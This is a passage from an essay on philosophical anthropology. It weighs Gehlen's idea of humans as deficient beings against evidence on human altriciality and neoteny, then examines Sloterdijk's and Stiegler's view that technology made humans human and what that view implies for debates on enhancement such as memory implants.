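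Both estimates are indirect, and people may have occasionally worn hides without a new kind of louse evolving. But the gap is about a million years, so clothing can hardly have caused the loss of fur, although a simple application of Alsberg's theory would require that it did. Gehlen is right that people were naked before they wore clothes. But they survived that way for a very long time, so bare skin did not threaten their survival in the places where it evolved. It became a deficiency when people had to cope with cold, and clothes then compensated for it.

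### Why newborns are helpless

The newborn human brain is about 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees. These figures come from work by Jeremy DeSilva and Julie Lesnik, whose *Brain Size at Birth throughout Human Evolution* (2008) drew on the brains of 362 newborns and 2,802 adults from eight species of monkeys and apes, humans included. The human percentage is low largely because the adult brain is so big, so it need not mean that the brain is small or unfinished at birth. Gehlen himself noted that a newborn human's brain weighs about three times as much as a newborn ape's.

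Alonso Fernández treats as settled the explanation that upright walking narrowed the birth canal while heads grew, so mothers had to give birth before the head became too large. Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) challenged this in *Metabolic Hypothesis for Human Altriciality*. They compared pregnancy across primates and found that human pregnancy is about five weeks longer than expected for the mother's size. They also calculated that a birth canal some three centimetres wider would let through a baby as developed as a newborn chimpanzee, and they saw little evidence that such a pelvis would make walking much less efficient. In their view, birth comes when the fetus is about to need more energy than the mother's metabolism can supply. Their data make this plausible but do not prove it, because birth could coincide with the energy limit without being caused by it.

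Some researchers still argue that the pelvis helps explain why human infants are born helpless. Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Finite-Element Simulations Reveal Early Origin of Complex Human Birth Pattern*, simulated births in reconstructed pelvises of *Australopithecus*, which walked upright but had a small brain. Heads of the size expected for an ape fitted badly, and smaller ones passed. They concluded that *Australopithecus* already had helpless infants who needed care from several adults. If so, helplessness began before the brain grew much larger. The result rests on a few damaged pelvises and on assumptions about the soft tissue that once lined them.

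In *The Evolution of Human Altriciality and Brain Development in Comparative Context*, Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) compared 140 species of placental mammals to see how unusual human newborns are, and reconstructed how quickly each lineage had changed. Humans had moved towards immaturity faster than any other lineage, measured by the share of adult brain size present at birth. But this share fell mainly because the brain came to grow more after birth, and the newborn brain had changed much less. Only a few steps in brain development had shifted from before birth to after it, chiefly the insulation of certain nerve pathways. Many other mammals are less developed at birth than humans.

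This weakens the claim that humans are born a year too early, which Portmann, Gehlen and Alonso Fernández all make in some version. Portmann's more important observation still holds, because the human brain does most of its growing after birth, among other people.

### What is left of neoteny

Only parts of Bolk's theory that humans retain fetal traits have survived. In *Comparison of Cranial Ontogenetic Trajectories among Great Apes and Humans*, Mitteroecker, Gunz and colleagues (2004) measured 268 human and ape skulls from individuals of different ages. They found that human skulls already differed markedly from those of apes around birth, and that a change in the timing of growth could not by itself explain the adult human face. Humans' long legs are also not a fetal trait.

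Some human tissues do develop late. Somel, Franz and colleagues (2009), in *Transcriptional Neoteny in the Human Brain*, compared gene activity in the prefrontal cortex of humans, chimpanzees and macaques of various ages. They found a delay in humans only in a particular group of genes. Biologists can therefore call certain features neotenic without accepting that one general slowing of development produced the human form. A delay is also not in itself a deficiency, since a brain that matures slowly may have longer to learn.

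The claim that the human hand is archaic has better support. Almécija, Smaers and Jungers (2015), in *The Evolution of Human and Ape Hand Proportions*, compared living and fossil species and concluded that the human ratio of thumb to fingers has changed rather little since the last ancestor shared with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee fingers, by contrast, grew longer. But humans and apes both descend from a common ancestor that was neither, so an old trait in one organ does not mean that apes descended from humans.

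### In Gehlen's defence

Gehlen could answer some of these objections by pointing to his caveat that "deficient being" only compares humans with animals. Understood this way, the term makes no claim about what came first, so the tiger, Portmann's crab and most of the fossils do not count against it. It describes a dependence that exists now, since few people could live for long without tools, fire or the help of others. It cannot explain how that dependence arose, although Gehlen wanted it to explain technology.

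Blumenberg offers a better defence of Gehlen's idea, which he praised for changing the question. Philosophers had asked what extra gift, such as reason, sets humans apart, and after Gehlen they had to ask how such a deficient creature can exist at all. Blumenberg thought that survival can be taken for granted less in humans than in any other species. The question is fruitful even if Gehlen's answer is wrong, and Alsberg's theory can be read as another answer to it.

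Alonso Fernández also tries to save part of the thesis. He calls it indefensible for adults but true of infants, who cannot feed, move or protect themselves. Adults, he argues, have more abilities than they need for themselves, and had to develop them because their children were so helpless. The species is therefore deficient in its infants and "superabundant" in its adults. This avoids Pavanini's dilemma, because on this account no helpless creature ever had to survive alone.

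Hengstenberg objected that, by the same reasoning, every animal that hatches or is born helpless in a nest would be a deficient being. The comparison of 140 mammals strengthens this objection. Alonso Fernández can still say that human children need help for an unusually long time, but they first need someone to carry and feed them. He therefore places language and family life before most of what Gehlen called culture.

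## Sloterdijk and Stiegler: technology as the origin of the human

Paul Alsberg attributed the weakness of the human body to tool use, but his account still began with an animal without tools. Two later philosophers, the German Peter Sloterdijk (born 1947) and the Frenchman Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), deny that humans ever existed before technology. Their thesis, called originary technicity, is that technology is part of what made humans human. If it is true, enhancement can neither spoil a natural human being nor make up for what such a being lacked.

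### The fiction of the deficient being

*Foams* (2004) is the last volume of Sloterdijk's trilogy *Spheres*, which presents human history as the building of protective interiors, from the womb to the hut and the city. One chapter, "The Fiction of the Deficient Being", attacks Gehlen on biological and political grounds.

The biological objection is that Gehlen cannot explain the origin of his deficient being. In passages that Alonso Fernández quotes, Sloterdijk calls it absurd to begin human history with an animal unfit to live and finds it obscure how natural evolution could have produced one. Selection favoured the traits that humans have, so these must have helped their owners to survive and breed. This slightly overstates the case, because a trait can also spread as a side effect of another. But side effects will not explain a whole body made of handicaps, and Gehlen offers no better explanation.

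Sloterdijk also has a theory about why the idea appealed to people. As Europe grew richer in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, it became harder to see want as an unavoidable part of human life. Conservative thinkers therefore attributed want to human nature itself, so that prosperity could not remove it. Educated people no longer believed in original sin, and "original deficiency" gave them a more attractive reason for pessimism.

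Alonso Fernández replies that Gehlen took up the idea mainly because of new findings in biology, such as the work on neoteny, which Sloterdijk mentions only as a stimulating novelty. He also thinks calling Gehlen hostile to biology is an exaggeration, though he agrees that Gehlen went too far in denying human instincts. He is right about Gehlen's sources, but Portmann knew much the same biology and used weak instincts to argue for learning, whereas Gehlen used them to argue for discipline and strong institutions. Biology alone does not explain that difference, so Sloterdijk's suspicion may be justified there. But a claim that is convenient for conservatives can still be true, so the suspicion does not count against the thesis itself.

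In Sloterdijk's own account, humans owe their bodies to generations of care, rather than having turned to culture to rescue a hopeless body. Groups protected their members so well that they could survive with bare skin and a delicate build, and the same protection favoured larger brains and a longer youth. He compares this to an incubator whose effect is self-reinforcing and benefits adults as well as children. The human being is therefore a "luxury being", an animal that could become delicate because it was protected.

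Sloterdijk's idea of luxury reminds Alonso Fernández of the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who held that human needs are needs for the superfluous. But Ortega also described the human as an animal that fell ill and went on living, so he combined luxury with lack. Luxury and deficiency are closer than Sloterdijk's tone suggests, because both terms measure humans against unprotected animals and describe a body that could not cope if its protection failed. Sloterdijk's real disagreement with Gehlen is about the order of events, because he thinks the protection came before the deficiency.

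### How shelter changed the body

Sloterdijk's essay *The Domestication of Being* (2000) explains how this could have happened. It starts from Martin Heidegger, who thought that things show themselves as what they are only to humans, in what he called a clearing, and who refused to let biology explain this. Sloterdijk asks how an animal got into the clearing. According to Ferreira de Barros, Pavanini and Lemmens (2023), in *Peter Sloterdijk's Philosophy of Technology*, he took the main idea from the sociologist Dieter Claessens, who had it from Alsberg and the American biologist Hugh Miller. Together with his earlier book *Im selben Boot* ("In the same boat"), the essay gives roughly this sequence:

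1. A group of prehuman animals learns to keep danger at a distance, by throwing things and later by using fire.
2. Inside this protected ring, predators and weather kill fewer of them, so selection from outside weakens.
3. Their young can be born less developed and take longer to grow up, because the group shelters them as a womb would.
4. As in Alsberg's account, tools take over the work of organs, and the body changes and comes to depend on them. Paws become hands, and brains grow.

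For Sloterdijk, sharp stones also made it possible to separate things by cutting and so to tell them apart. In this way technology turned an animal's surroundings into a human world. Heidegger called the essence of modern technology *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". Sloterdijk changes the word to *Gehäuse*, a housing.

Weaker selection cannot be the whole explanation. If cold and predators stop killing the less robust, bodies will vary more, but this does not explain why brains grew. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues fill this gap when they write that technical behaviour selected for bodies suited to making, using and passing on artefacts. Selection therefore changed direction rather than simply stopping. Even so, much of the account is guesswork, and Sloterdijk himself calls it a "fantastical reconstruction". Some of his examples also weaken it. He lists palisades among the devices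 that protected early groups, but palisades came with settled life, far too late to shape the body.

Sloterdijk still takes from Gehlen the idea of world-openness and an interest in how cultural practices form mind and body. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues therefore suggest counting him as a present-day philosophical anthropologist. Lucci, in *Tra invarianti antropologiche e antropologia storica*, argues that he belongs only partly to the tradition of Scheler, Plessner and Gehlen. That seems right, because Gehlen used world-openness to explain human history, whereas Sloterdijk thinks world-openness itself needs a historical explanation.

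### The quarrel over the human park

In 1999 Sloterdijk gave a lecture, *Rules for the Human Park*, at Elmau in Bavaria. He described humanists' attempt to civilise people through reading as one episode in the long process by which humans have domesticated themselves. He speculated that genetic engineering might one day take over this task, since literary education was losing its influence.

The lecture caused a public scandal. Jürgen Habermas, Axel Honneth and their allies in the press, including Thomas Assheuer, accused Sloterdijk of covertly supporting eugenics. Some journalists took the lecture as a call to breed a new master race. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues consider the charges unfounded. They point out that the lecture mentions genetic engineering only in passing and that its main claim is about the past, that techniques made *Homo sapiens* what it is. Sloterdijk's defenders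 add that people need to know how humans were made before they can sensibly discuss altering them.

The defence succeeds against the accusation that Sloterdijk proposed a breeding programme, because speculating about a technology is not recommending it. But his language gave critics some reason for alarm. In *Im selben Boot* he had already called the making of the human a kind of breeding, using the word to cover shelter, tools and upbringing. Once the discussion includes genetic engineering, the same word makes it easy to miss the difference between raising children and selecting them. Gehlen's *Zucht* had the same ambiguity in 1940. Even if humans domesticated themselves without a plan, it does not follow that anyone has the authority to continue the process deliberately.

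Sloterdijk calls all such techniques anthropotechnics, the practices by which humans shape themselves and one another. In *You Must Change Your Life* (2009) he writes mainly about exercise, in which repetition changes the person who practises. A pianist's daily scales, for instance, change how she hears and moves. He follows Nietzsche in treating asceticism as widespread and as fundamentally a way of concentrating the will rather than denying it. He takes from Michel Foucault a range of cases, from institutions drilling their inmates to exercises that people set themselves.

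This emphasis on practice suggests a distinction that the 1999 lecture had blurred. Someone who learns poems by heart changes through her own effort, and can stop. Someone who receives a memory implant consents to the change, but a surgeon makes it. An embryo whose genes a doctor alters neither practises nor consents. All three are anthropotechnics in the broad sense, so the label does little to distinguish them. Sloterdijk's account of exercise gives a reason to value learning poems by heart that does not apply to altering an embryo's genes.

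Sloterdijk does not share the transhumanist hope of escaping human weakness either. In *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983) he attacked the engineer and philosopher Friedrich Dessauer, whose theory of technology he thought centred on a person who no longer suffers, having turned entirely into prosthesis. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues see in Dessauer's theory a forerunner of present fantasies about an invulnerable, enhanced superhuman, which the later Sloterdijk rejects as impractical and implausible. Engineers might prove him wrong about feasibility, but his own account of human history offers a better argument. Each new layer of protection has made humans more dependent on it, so a person whose organs were all artificial would be the most dependent human yet.

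Sloterdijk hopes for a gentler kind of technology, which he calls homeotechnics, that works with nature's processes rather than against them. He considers biotechnology a candidate. The idea offers some guidance on how to intervene in a body, but a genetic change can imitate natural processes perfectly and still serve a bad purpose.

### The default of origin

Stiegler (1998) had already reached a similar position in *Technics and Time, 1*, first published in French in 1994. He drew on Plato's myth of Epimetheus, who forgot to give humans any natural powers. Philosophers usually remember his brother Prometheus, who stole fire. Stiegler thinks the forgetting matters as much as the theft, because humans exist as humans only through both.

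Stiegler reads the myth as saying that humans were incomplete from the start, rather than complete beings who later lost something. He writes that there was "nothing at the origin but the fault", which he calls the *défaut d'origine*, or default of origin. *Défaut* can mean a flaw or an absence. Humans have a flawed origin in the sense that they have no origin of their own, since there was never a time when their nature was complete and technology had not yet arrived.

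Stiegler finds support in the classicist Jean-Pierre Vernant's work on the poet Hesiod, who tells of a golden age when humans dined with the gods. Food in that age came already harvested and cooked, so it was hardly a state of nature. When the age ended, humans lost the company of immortals. He therefore connects technology with mortality and time. The name Prometheus suggests foresight, and Epimetheus suggests the understanding that comes only after a mistake. Toolmakers need both. They also know that they will die, but not when, and so live in expectation, which can turn into hope or fear.

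### Memory in flint

For the prehistory, Stiegler relies on *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65) by the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who held that human evolution began with the feet and not with the brain. Upright posture freed the hands from walking, and the hands in turn freed the face from grasping. Hands could then use tools, and faces could speak. His chief witness was *Zinjanthropus*, a small-brained fossil that excavators in East Africa had found in 1959 near stone tools. (Palaeontologists now place it in *Paranthropus*, so it is a poor candidate for the first human.)

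Leroi-Gourhan called the transfer of skills and memories into tools and language "exteriorisation". Stiegler accepts the term but finds it paradoxical, because it seems to require an inside that existed first, with plans and ideas waiting to come out. He denies that there was one. He argues that the ability to plan and the working of stone each made the other possible, so inside and outside formed together. A prosthesis, he writes, "does not replace what would have been there before it"; it is added, and the human body is human only with it.

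The maker of a hand axe had to choose where to strike a large flake from a block and then trim it to a shape already in mind. Leroi-Gourhan credited early toolmakers with this technical intelligence, but reserved symbolic thought and the awareness of death for later humans. Stiegler objects that this gives humanity a second origin, in which the mind appears after tools, even though any toolmaking already involves anticipation. He is right that planning began before *Homo sapiens*, but he moves too easily from foreseeing the next blow on a stone to foreseeing one's own death.

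His main concept concerns how experience survives. He distinguishes three kinds of memory:

- **Genetic memory** passes from parents to offspring and takes in nothing that an individual has learned.
- **Epigenetic memory**, in his use of the word, is what a nervous system acquires during one life. It disappears when the individual dies.
- **Epiphylogenetic memory** is experience that tools and language preserve, so that later generations can inherit it.

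A worked flint belongs to the third kind. It carries a trace of how somebody made it, and the next maker can start from there. Stiegler calls this process epiphylogenesis and thinks it also altered the brain. Once inherited tools stood between people and their environment, different mutations became useful, and selection could favour brains that worked well with tools. The theory doesn't require acquired skills to be inherited biologically, so it avoids the Lamarckian fault that Ebke suspected in Alsberg.

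This part is plausible, and the spread of dairy farming offers a later parallel. Where people kept herds, the ability to digest milk in adulthood became an advantage and grew more common. Stiegler's boundary between humans and other animals is less secure. He says that in life without technology, everything an individual learns is lost to the species when that individual dies. Young chimpanzees, however, learn to crack nuts from older ones, and the stones they use may lie in the same place for years. He could answer that chimpanzees have a little technology too, but then technology would no longer separate humans from other animals. The human capacity to keep adding to what others have left behind is still a large difference, though perhaps one of degree.

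### Does deficiency come back?

The bibliography of *Technics and Time, 1* does not include Gehlen. Stiegler argues instead with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined an original human who already walked upright and used his hands, needed no tools, and lost his natural state once he acquired them. Gehlen, by contrast, thought the original human was helpless and that technology rescued him. But both began with a creature that was already human before it acquired technology, so Stiegler's argument applies to Gehlen as well.

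Stiegler may seem merely to have renamed the deficient being. He describes humans as naked, premature and "without qualities", and says that the gift of technical skill "is there to compensate". Out of context, these lines could be Gehlen's. Even Leroi-Gourhan explained tools as the only solution for a being "whose hands and teeth had become completely useless as weapons", and Stiegler quotes him without objection.

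His defence depends on whether the lack came before technology. In Gehlen's explanation it did, and it could in principle have existed alone. In Stiegler's, nobody first lacked technology and then got it, just as nobody is first a goalkeeper and then in need of other players. This defence works against the deficiency premise. The word "compensate" also appears in a commentary on Plato's story, where it is natural.

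But part of the objection still applies. Stiegler contrasts animals, which have received definite qualities, with humans, who have received none and must invent their own. Gehlen drew the same contrast between specialised animals and the unspecialised human, and it is no more convincing in Stiegler's version. Stiegler's own account of prehistory gives humans an upright skeleton, free hands and a face that can speak, which are all fairly specific qualities. He would do better to say that such a body develops its abilities only with tools and other people, which is true and does not require humans to lack qualities.

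### Enhancement without a natural human

If there was never a natural human untouched by technology, critics of enhancement cannot rely on the familiar objection that a memory implant corrupts such a body. Nor can supporters defend the implant as the repair of an original defect, since that defense also assumes a human who existed before technology.

Both sides keep part of their argument. A body can be worth protecting whatever its origin. The President's Council on Bioethics' warning against upsetting the balance of body and mind concerns how bodies work now, so Sloterdijk's prehistory gives no reason to dismiss it. Supporters of enhancement can still say that technology has always altered human bodies. But those changes took hundreds of thousands of years and nobody intended them, so they are little help in deciding whether a surgeon may alter a body deliberately.

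The two philosophers differ on how much is at stake. Sloterdijk's luxury being lacks nothing essential, so an implant would be one more comfort, and people would have to decide whether it is worth the added dependence. Stiegler's human has no fixed qualities apart from technology, so a new device may change what a person is. He also warns that the new qualities people produce may turn out to belong to technology and not to them. An implant that its manufacturer can update or switch off would be an example.

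Stiegler's theory of memory also suggests a comparison between a memory implant and a notebook. Both store what a brain would lose, but a woman's children can read her notebook after she dies, whereas a private implant may preserve everything she ever heard without passing any of it on. If inheritable memory made humans what they are, the notebook continues that history better than the implant does. This undermines the claim that the more advanced device must be the more human one, though it is no reason to forbid the implant.

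On Stiegler's account, too, the idea of becoming "posthuman" has little content. Brains and faces changed so much between the first toolmakers and people today that he finds hardly anything constant except technology. An enhanced descendant would therefore not leave humanity behind merely by relying more on technology. This means that becoming posthuman can serve neither as a goal for transhumanists nor as a limit for their opponents to defend.

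Stiegler treats what humans may do with their techniques as a political question, and he finds this view in the myth as well. When Hermes brings justice and respect to humankind, he asks Zeus whether to distribute them like medicine, which one expert can practise for many people. Zeus tells him to give everyone a share. Stiegler emphasises that the gift comes without instructions, so people have to work out what justice requires in each situation. On this view, a surgeon who can fit a memory implant has no greater say than anyone else in whether a society should want such implants.
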